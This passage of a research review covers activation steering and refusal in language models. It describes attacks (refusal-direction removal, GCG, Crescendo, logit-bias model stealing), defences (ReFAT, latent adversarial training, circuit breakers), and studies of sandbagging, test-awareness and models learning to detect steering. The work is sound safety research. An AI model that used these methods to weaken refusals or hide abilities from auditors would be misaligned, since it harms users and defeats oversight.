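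| Model | $\gamma_1$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −125.2 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −180.7 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −193.4 | 88% |

In the largest model, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to it. The relationship is strong in five models and absent in the smallest, but the reported statistics imply that it rests on only about nine vectors per model. Li and colleagues conclude from the steeper slopes in larger models that these models are more sensitive, but the slope also depends on vector length, which can differ between models.

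To test whether the overlap causes the harm, they removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15 to 25%, so the overlap accounts for only a small part of the effect, even though similarity to the refusal direction predicts most of the differences between vectors. One plausible reason is that vectors opposed to the refusal direction also tend to oppose other safety-related directions.

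### The disagreement over cause

Li and colleagues attribute the harm to steering vectors' overlap with the directions that control refusal. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this cannot explain their results. The 30 most harmful features they found had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with Llama's refusal direction. Random directions barely overlap with it either, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$. Overlap alone also doesn't easily explain why harmful vectors transfer poorly between prompts. If every harmful vector simply weakened refusal, a vector that broke a well-defended request should also break nearly all the weakly defended ones, but Korznikov and colleagues saw only a slight tendency of this kind.

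Given their own averaging experiment, however, the successful vectors probably did share something relevant to refusal, though not necessarily the standard refusal direction. Averaging vectors cancels much of what differs between them and preserves what they have in common. For example, if 20 random vectors each have a similarity of 0.03 with some shared direction and are otherwise unrelated, their average, scaled back to full length, has a similarity of about $0.03\times\sqrt{20}\approx0.13$ with that direction. In most of the models, the averaged vector worked much better than single random vectors on requests that were not used to choose it.

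Goyal and Daumé III's results are also evidence against attributing the harm to that one refusal direction. One of their methods modifies only a direction orthogonal to it, yet the share of safe responses to jailbroken requests fell by 9 to 25 points. The harm could come from other refusal directions, such as those in Wollschläger and colleagues' cones. Later layers could also convert an unrelated change into one along the original refusal direction, or strong steering could disrupt the computation that detects harmful requests.

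The most useful test would be to steer a model and then, at every later layer, restore its activations along all known refusal directions to their unsteered values. If refusals returned, the harm passed through those directions, whatever the steering vector's angle to them; otherwise, another mechanism would be needed to explain it. The test would have to use random, feature and trait vectors in the same model at matched strengths, because the two groups of researchers used different vectors and mostly different models.

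A simpler test is to reverse each vector. Under the overlap explanation, opposite vectors should have opposite effects, while general disruption should do harm in both directions. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report results that fit the overlap explanation in one model and general disruption in another. Under refusal suppression, strong steering in one direction raised attack success on Qwen2.5 7B by 27.3 points, and steering in the other lowered it by 17.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, Korznikov and colleagues' main model, both directions raised it, by 36.7 and 13.2 points. However, these figures combine three trait vectors, and Llama's unsteered rate was too close to zero to fall much, so different vectors may have caused the rises in the two directions. Separate results for each vector would show whether they did.

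### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci's main proposal is a repair that does not depend on knowing the cause. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, learns which direction to remove from a vector instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. Projecting the learned direction $\hat b$ out of the original vector $v$ gives the repaired vector. A program chooses $\hat b$ by gradient descent with three aims:

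$$\min_{\hat b}\;L_{\text{safety}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{effect}}\le\varepsilon_e,\qquad L_{\text{false refusal}}\le0.$$

The safety term compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests, some of them inside jailbreak templates. It looks only at a set $R$ of tokens that are typical of refusals, such as "cannot", and computes

$$\sum_{s\in R}p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

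where $p$ is the unsteered model's probability for a token and $q$ the steered model's. If steering lowers the probability of a refusal token from 0.8 to 0.4, that token contributes a loss of 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the contribution is −0.09, so the program has a reason to make the model safer than it was without steering.

The effect term keeps the repaired vector useful by limiting how far the model's output on prompts about the trait can move from its output under the original vector. The false refusal term penalises any increase in refusal tokens on harmless requests. The program gives each constraint a weight that grows while the model violates it and shrinks once the model satisfies it.

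The researchers tested vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates averaged over these three traits and seven kinds of prompt (plain requests and six jailbreaks), with the worst rate for a single combination of trait and prompt in brackets.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
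| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repair also worked against three automated attacks, including GCG, that were not used to learn the direction. At every strength tested, the average attack success rate with repaired vectors was at most 5 points above the unsteered rate. The vectors' intended effect ranged from about 88% of its original size on Qwen2.5 14B to 113% on Llama. On XSTest, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

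Both constraints are necessary. For the vector that makes Llama accept correction, the full method left false refusals slightly below the unsteered level. Without the limit on false refusals, they rose by 13.2 points. With neither constraint, they rose by 50.4 points and the vector's intended effect reversed. Removing two directions instead of one from a power-seeking vector lowered attack success slightly more but more than halved the vector's effect on power-seeking.

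Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's harmful part is largely separable from its useful part. Their results are better evidence that a vector can be repaired than that it contained a distinct harmful part, because removing a learned direction can also add something new. If $v$ has length 1 and the learned direction $\hat b$ lies at 80° to it, the repaired vector keeps 97% of $v$ and gains a component of length 0.17 at right angles to it. The direction of that component is unconstrained, so it may make refusals more likely. This could explain part of the improvement over the unsteered models.

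The method's optimisation may not find the best solution or satisfy the constraints exactly. The safety term covers only the first four tokens of a reply, so it doesn't directly protect against an answer that turns harmful later. The main experiments used the three traits that respond most reliably to steering, in models with at most 14 billion parameters. An attacker could also run the same optimisation with the safety term reversed, to search for a vector that keeps its advertised effect while weakening refusals as much as possible.

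### Other side effects and attempts to predict them

Steering can accidentally change behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented in 2026, measures five steering methods on 18 datasets, covering nine aspects of safety in three models. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76% when the researchers steered a different behaviour. Steering a model to stop refusing often damaged its judgments of everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering related to hallucination shifted political views by as much as 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another. The side effects followed no clear pattern across methods, models and behaviours, so testing one model does little to predict the side effects in another.

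A steering vector made for a narrow task can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly elsewhere. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (2025) reports that a steering vector optimised on a single example similarly made harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely.

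In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code. For each model, they averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 programming requests and added three times that average to the original model's activations. On the StrongREJECT set of harmful requests, Qwen3.5 27B gave coherent harmful answers 0% of the time originally, 19.8% after fine-tuning and 23.3% when steered. In all six models, steering did more harm than the fine-tuning it was derived from.

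That comparison depends heavily on the strength of the steering. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, adding the average change at its original size produced harmful answers 0.3% of the time. The rate peaked at 37.4% at two and a half times that size and fell to zero at five times, when nearly all the output was incoherent. The test requests were openly harmful, so the results may reflect weaker refusals more than a general change in the model's behaviour. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code caused no comparable harm, so the content of the training data mattered, whereas in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments even random vectors weakened refusals. Cao and colleagues suggest that different ways of constructing vectors may explain part of the conflict between studies.

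Developers would benefit from knowing which vectors are risky before they use them. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict two properties of SAE features from measurements that require no steering. The first is whether a feature has a consistent effect in different contexts, and the second is how many other features it disturbs. The measurements include how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features and how often they are active together. If steering by $\alpha d$ is a small change to the activation $h$, another feature $\phi_j$ changes by approximately

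$$\alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(h)^{\top}d,$$

so a direction $d$ that overlaps with many others should disturb more of them.

Duan measured 300 features in each of four models. The predictions beat simpler ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active, but the most useful measurement differed between models. When Duan used the predictions to select features for new contexts in GPT-2, the selected features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they disturbed fewer other features but their effects were not more consistent, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was partial.

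Duan did not measure harmful compliance, so a feature that scores well could still weaken refusals. Such predictions can narrow the choice of features, but developers still have to test the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests, including automated attacks, whenever developers change the vector, its strength or the layers where it acts.

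## Turning attacks on activations into safeguards

Researchers also disturb a model's activations to weaken its refusals while they train it to refuse. Recovery training is similar, but it supplies the start of a harmful answer instead of changing the activations. Auditors use similar interventions to test whether a model's good behaviour is real.

### Training without the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one small model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested whether other attacks do the same. They ran four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR, on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and compared each model's activations on successful jailbreak prompts with its activations on the same requests without the jailbreak. For every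 attack, the average change pointed away from refusal far more than chance would explain. When they reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost entirely stopped working, which is good causal evidence that the attacks depend on suppressing that direction.

Their defence, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the direction while the model learns to refuse:

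$$\min_\theta\;-q\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x;H-R)\big]-(1-q)\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x;H)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $r$ is a refusal, $H$ is the model's activations, and $H-R$ is the same activations without the refusal direction. The program removes the direction with probability $q$. The last term preserves helpful answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. The refusal direction changes as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs normally, without the direction being removed.

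Adversarial training usually has to search for a damaging input or disturbance at every step. ReFAT already has one, so it needs only 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2, a defence that trains on freshly optimised GCG prompts, needs 2,566 times as many. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the fourth shows how many safe XSTest prompts the model answered.

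| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Safe prompts answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | 7.24 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 6.85 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% | 6.66 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 6.98 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples barely changed attack success rates, so ReFAT's gain comes from removing the direction during training. ReFAT cut the success rate of the direction-removal attack from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma 7B and from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral 7B. It did not increase Llama's false refusals on XSTest, but this was an easy test because the training data included 150 other prompts from the same benchmark.

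The protection against direction removal may also be narrower than it looks, because Yu and colleagues computed the direction the same way for training and testing, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal. Some GCG prompts still succeeded by making the model answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions. They also warn that an operator could use adversarial training to suppress any content it dislikes, harmful or not.

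### Training against the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the most damaging change instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,r\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,h\big).$$

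The function $f_\theta$ computes the activations for a harmful request $x$, and $g_\theta$ turns them into an output. The loss $\mathcal L$ is low when a given text is likely. Each training step first finds the change to the activations $\delta^*$, within a length limit, that makes a harmful answer $h$ most likely. It then updates the weights to make the refusal $r$ likely despite that change. Zhou, Li and Wang optimize a defensive suffix with the same nested objective, but without changing the weights.

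An earlier, untargeted version by Stephen Casper and colleagues searched for changes that made the desired answer less likely, without aiming at a particular harmful one. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

In the main experiments, the program disturbed four layers at once as well as the input embeddings. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

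| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Llama 2 7B answered 96.2% of harmless requests, down from 97.6%. The training took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training.

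It is less clear how much of the benefit came from disturbing the inner layers. On Llama 2, disturbing only the embeddings had already reduced GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little room for further reduction. Sheshadri and colleagues also estimate that for some attacks, most of the answers their judge counted as harmful may have been harmless, so the true success rates may be lower.

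LAT gives little protection against someone who removes the refusal direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat after removing each one's refusal direction, computed from its own activations. The original refused 20.4% of harmful requests, a version with untargeted LAT 16.9%, and a version trained only against disturbed embeddings 38.1%. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, so LAT showed no benefit over the original.

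The reason may be that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the original model. One vector could therefore capture more of what an attacker needs to remove. The LAT model's vector was also the most effective against the other two versions. This is a small example of the alignment paradox. In Yu and colleagues' tests, targeted LAT also left Llama 3 8B vulnerable to direction removal, which succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% without LAT.

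### Circuit breakers

ReFAT and LAT both train a model to refuse even when it is under attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that instead disrupts the process that produces harmful text. If an attack gets past the refusal, the method redirects the model's activations and the answer breaks down, often into nonsense.

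The training uses a frozen copy of the original model. Let $h_o(x)$ be the frozen model's activation on a text $x$ and $h_c(x)$ that of the model in training. The two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\cos(h_o(x_s),h_c(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{retain}}=\big\|h_o(x_r)-h_c(x_r)\big\|,$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ a harmless one. Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is $(3,4)$. A new activation of $(4,3)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it, so the loss is high. At $(4,-3)$ the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. The loss doesn't reward going further, and at a similarity of −1 the activation would merely lie on the same line in reverse. Rerouting gets all the weight at the start of training, and by the end both losses count equally.

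The training data contain harmful answers but no attack prompts, so the method doesn't require knowing how an attacker will obtain them. For Llama 3, the researchers often left out the harmful request too, because with the request included, the original model's activations might represent a refusal. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
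|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% → 7.5% | 69.5% → 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
| Forced opening | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Steering against refusal | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% → 9.6% | 92.1% → 15.7% |

Circuit breakers lowered MT-Bench scores by less than 0.1 points. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. In a test of software tool use that forced Llama to begin with a function call, circuit breakers reduced harmful calls by more than 80%.

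Later evaluations were less favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made three simple changes to the attack on input embeddings, after which it succeeded on every request against both models. On Llama, two of the changes raised the success rate to 51.7%, and giving the attack 20 chances per request raised it to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler treat the attack as a sanity check because it needs the model's weights and also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. Its success shows that the harmful knowledge is still in the model and that a determined attacker with the weights can reach it.

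Multi-turn attacks are a more practical threat, since they require no access to the weights. According to *D-Judge* (2026), circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of five such attacks on Llama 3 8B from 45.6% to 17.0%. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, still succeeded in 54.2% of automated attempts, only slightly less often than against the original model. That test covered just ten harmful goals and let the attacker take back up to ten turns. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

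Circuit breakers can also make answers to harmless requests incoherent, which a count of refusals does not reveal. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) counted incoherent answers to requests from OR-Bench that are harmless but resemble harmful ones. With circuit breakers, Llama 3 answered 77% of these requests incoherently and Mistral 22.1%. MT-Bench scores probably did not show this problem because few of the benchmark's questions look dangerous.

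Wertheizer and colleagues' own method aims to stop attacks optimised on one model from working on another. It pushes the defended model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a different model and towards the defended model's refusal direction. This reduced the success rate of such attacks to at most 1.1% on five models, without making their answers incoherent. Attacks on the defended models' embeddings still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

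### Adding a bad trait so that the model need not learn it

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as well as its refusals. Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to hallucinate (state made-up facts). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they can also serve as a warning, because the component of the last prompt token's activation along a persona vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the reply.

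Subtracting a persona vector during generation weakens the trait it represents. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops afterwards. Suppose a model's activations have a component of 1 along the trait's direction, and the training data would push it to 5. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to supply the missing 4. If steering supplies the 4 instead, the model already fits this aspect of the data, so the weights don't need to change to fit it. When training ends and the steering is removed, the component is still about 1.

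ReFAT also disturbs activations only during training, but with the opposite effect. It pushes the model towards compliance while training it on examples of refusal, so the weights have to compensate. Preventative steering pushes the model in the same direction as the training examples. Someone who subtracted the vector during training could therefore make the weights learn an exaggerated form of the trait. In the numerical example, subtracting 4 would require the weights to supply 8, leaving a component of 9 after training.

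Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off. They expected this to encourage hallucination, because the model cannot distinguish new facts from invented ones. Fine-tuning without steering raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93% but made hallucination more common. Preventative steering and steering during generation could both bring hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was then 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering during generation. Preventative steering also preserved MMLU accuracy.

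Those tests did not measure refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues measured them in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), after fine-tuning three models on data that exhibited either sycophancy or hallucination. The table compares the results of fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering and at the greatest steering strength.

| Model | Attack success rate | Hallucination after steering |
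|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering thus changed refusals much more than hallucination, whose rate was between 89% and 100% without steering. But the steered models were not necessarily safer than they were before fine-tuning. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after fine-tuning on the hallucination data than on the sycophancy data (61% against 8% on Llama), so the hallucination data probably damaged refusals and steering mostly prevented that damage. Chen and Arditi suppressed hallucination much more completely, perhaps because they steered every layer while Tang and colleagues steered only one, though the two studies also used different training data.

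The safety tests gave conflicting results for sycophancy. On Qwen2.5 14B, compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while the StrongREJECT harm score fell from 67% to 61%. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance on XSTest fell. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise. General ability barely changed in any of these experiments, so it would have been a poor guide to safety.

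### Steering towards refusal at run time

A company can also use a refusal vector directly to strengthen refusal whenever the model runs. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused one dangerous request, tested candidates on 250 other prompts, and chose the feature that most reliably increased refusals. They then held its activation at 10 or 12 during generation.

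| Set-up | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Crescendo success | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature increased refusals of unsafe prompts but severely reduced the model's ability. At a setting of 12, its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model never refused a question on the ability tests, so false refusals cannot explain the loss. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the feature is also involved in computations unrelated to refusal. A system prompt protected better against Crescendo with almost no loss of ability, although it too increased false refusals.

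Conditional steering, which Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces this cost by steering only when a prompt looks suspicious. For example, a program can compare the prompt's activation $h$ with a direction $c$ that is typical of harmful requests, and add the refusal vector $v$ only above a threshold $\tau$:

$$h'=\begin{cases}h+\alpha v & \text{if }\cos(h,c)>\tau,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

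Suppose such a check flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in O'Brien and colleagues' test and 5% of the safe ones, regardless of how the model would have answered them. If the feature were held at 12 only on flagged prompts, the model would refuse about 92% of unsafe prompts and 9% of safe ones, compared with 96% and 68% when it is held there on every prompt. Steering would also no longer reduce the model's ability on most harmless questions. In practice, the check's errors would probably overlap with the model's, because a safe prompt that the check gets wrong is also one the model is likely to get wrong.

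If a check is accurate enough, steering may not be necessary. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama 3's activations and stopped the answer as soon as the classifier detected harm. At the same rate of false refusals as circuit breakers, the classifier reduced average attack success over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. But the attacks were not designed to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about a check can search for prompts that keep its score below the threshold.

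### Steering as a test of good behaviour

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Auditors can check for this by finding a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested and steering against it, as Tim Hua and colleagues did in 2025. If harmful behaviour then becomes more common, the original test probably underestimated it. But Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals, so auditors also need to steer with unrelated vectors of the same length. The increase is evidence that awareness of the test was suppressing harmful behaviour only if it is larger than the increase those vectors cause.

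Such audits assume that the model cannot tell that someone is steering it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this by training seven models to report when a vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. Before training, the models reported at most 8.1% of vectors. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of vectors for concepts not in its training data and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none.

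The ability to detect steering was specific to the kind of vector used in training. The Gemma 2 9B model almost never detected vectors from methods that produced quite different directions. These results show that a model can learn to detect steering, but are weaker evidence that models without such training do. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, nevertheless advises auditors to prepare for steering to fail. It points out that Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, can already recover from steering while answering.

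The detection training made models easier to steer, which may limit its use as an alarm against tampering. In five models, vectors that promote a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa then gave 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 32B, with and without a vector that promotes compliance.

| Steering strength | Compliance before detection training | Compliance after detection training |
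|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

The rise from 1% to 23% occurred without any steering, so the intended safeguard itself weakened refusals. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute this to fine-tuning, which can erode safety training even when the new examples are harmless. Half of their examples were ordinary instructions meant to preserve the model's other behaviour, but this was evidently not enough. Without a comparison model fine-tuned on something else, we cannot tell whether learning to detect steering weakened refusals further. The training also reduced general ability, most severely in Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

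Testers also remove safeguards to estimate what a model could do in the worst case. If a model refuses every question about a dangerous subject, testers learn little about what it could answer, and an attacker may be able to remove those refusals. Some models may also deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, researchers build models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then try to bring out the ability without the password.

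*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that recovers hidden abilities by replacing some of the model's activations. On a model with only a password lock, it recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After the researchers added circuit breakers, the same method made the model slightly worse (−11%), and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The model still had the ability, since it performed almost normally when given the password. A safeguard against attackers can therefore also mislead testers about a model's worst-case abilities. A developer can avoid this by testing the model before adding circuit breakers, but an outside tester who receives only the finished model doesn't have that option.

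## Restricting access and removing dangerous knowledge

Safeguards that act on activations leave a model's knowledge in place. To deny attackers what they need for a steering attack, a provider can withhold token probabilities and activations from its customers, and a developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. Researchers also affect what attackers can use when they decide what to publish.

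### Limits on token probabilities

In early 2024, OpenAI's interface showed customers the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let them add a number between −100 and 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers used logit bias to constrain a model's output or to imitate fine-tuning, as in Liu, Han and colleagues' work with small guide models.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that these two controls together leak part of the model. A transformer's last step multiplies an internal vector of length $h$, the model's width, by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A full list of logits may have 100,000 entries, but it can vary in only $h$ independent ways. An attacker who collects slightly more than $h$ such lists can therefore work out $h$. The same calculation gives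 $W$, up to an unknown $h\times h$ transformation.

To see logits outside the top five, the attacker uses the bias to lift hidden tokens into view. Suppose a bias of $B$ brings token $i$ into the top five beside a reference token $R$. Their log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$ contain the same normalising term, which cancels, so the original logits satisfy

$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B.$$

With $B=20$, $y_i=-0.5$ and $y_R=-3$, token $i$'s original logit is 17.5 below the reference token's. Each query reveals four tokens in this way.

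Extracting the whole matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, cost under $20. Carlini and colleagues estimated that doing the same for two versions of GPT-3.5 would cost $2,000 to $8,000. The matrix is a small part of the model. It has no obvious immediate use to an attacker and doesn't allow anyone to steer the model's activations.

The more relevant result for steering is that users can still recover the other probabilities when only five are shown, though this takes many queries. At four tokens per query, recovering the probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Emulated disalignment needs the full distribution at every step, so a 200-token reply would take about five million queries.

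OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. One suggested defence forbids customers from using logit bias and viewing log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive, but an attacker can still adjust a token's bias until it becomes the model's top choice, which reveals its logit indirectly. Removing logit bias would stop all the published versions of the attack, but customers would lose its legitimate uses.

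A third option is to replace logit bias with a list of tokens that the model may not produce. This would prevent the extraction and preserve some legitimate uses, but customers could still ban the words that usually begin a refusal, as they can with a grammar. Providers face a similar trade-off with prefilled answers, which Anthropic has withdrawn from newer models.

### Steering as a hosted service

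Customers can also buy access to a model's activations. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes Ember, a hosted service that lets customers find SAE features in a model, change their strength and save the altered version. Customers never receive the weights, so Goodfire can decide which features to offer and check the model's inputs and outputs.

According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing Ember. Safety researchers can ask for access to the removed features. The company also filters users' inputs and the model's outputs.

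Korznikov and colleagues' result with the "brand identity" feature on Goodfire's interface showed that removing features by topic cannot be enough. Filtering outputs is more promising because a filter can assess an answer regardless of which feature led to it, although harmful answers still came through in that test.

### How long access limits last

All these limits end when a developer releases the weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Restrictions on a closed model therefore prevent unrestricted access to its abilities only until an open-weight model matches them.

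*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this delay from scores on a common index of benchmarks. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

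The gap has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was only 71 days behind at its release. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cyber capabilities. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Even so, by any of these estimates, restricting access to a public closed model delays attackers by only months.

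### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer who plans to release weights can try to make the model hard to alter. TAR, one of the best-known methods, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training. In outline, such methods look for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_A\big[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big],$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack. The first term preserves ordinary abilities. The second rewards the model for still being bad at producing harmful text after the attack.

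This training protects only against the kinds of attack it simulates. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and a similar method, SEAM, against two techniques that need no fine-tuning: removing the refusal direction and forcing the opening of the answer. Adding either one raised the success rate of attacks from less than 10% to between 16 and 97%, because the dangerous knowledge was still in the model.

Kuo and colleagues then simulated the removal of refusal during training as well, in a method called ART. It reduced attack success in every setting and also worked when added to TAR, but success rates stayed above the level without an attack. They conclude that robust safety in open-weight models will require removing the dangerous knowledge itself.

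### Filtering the training data

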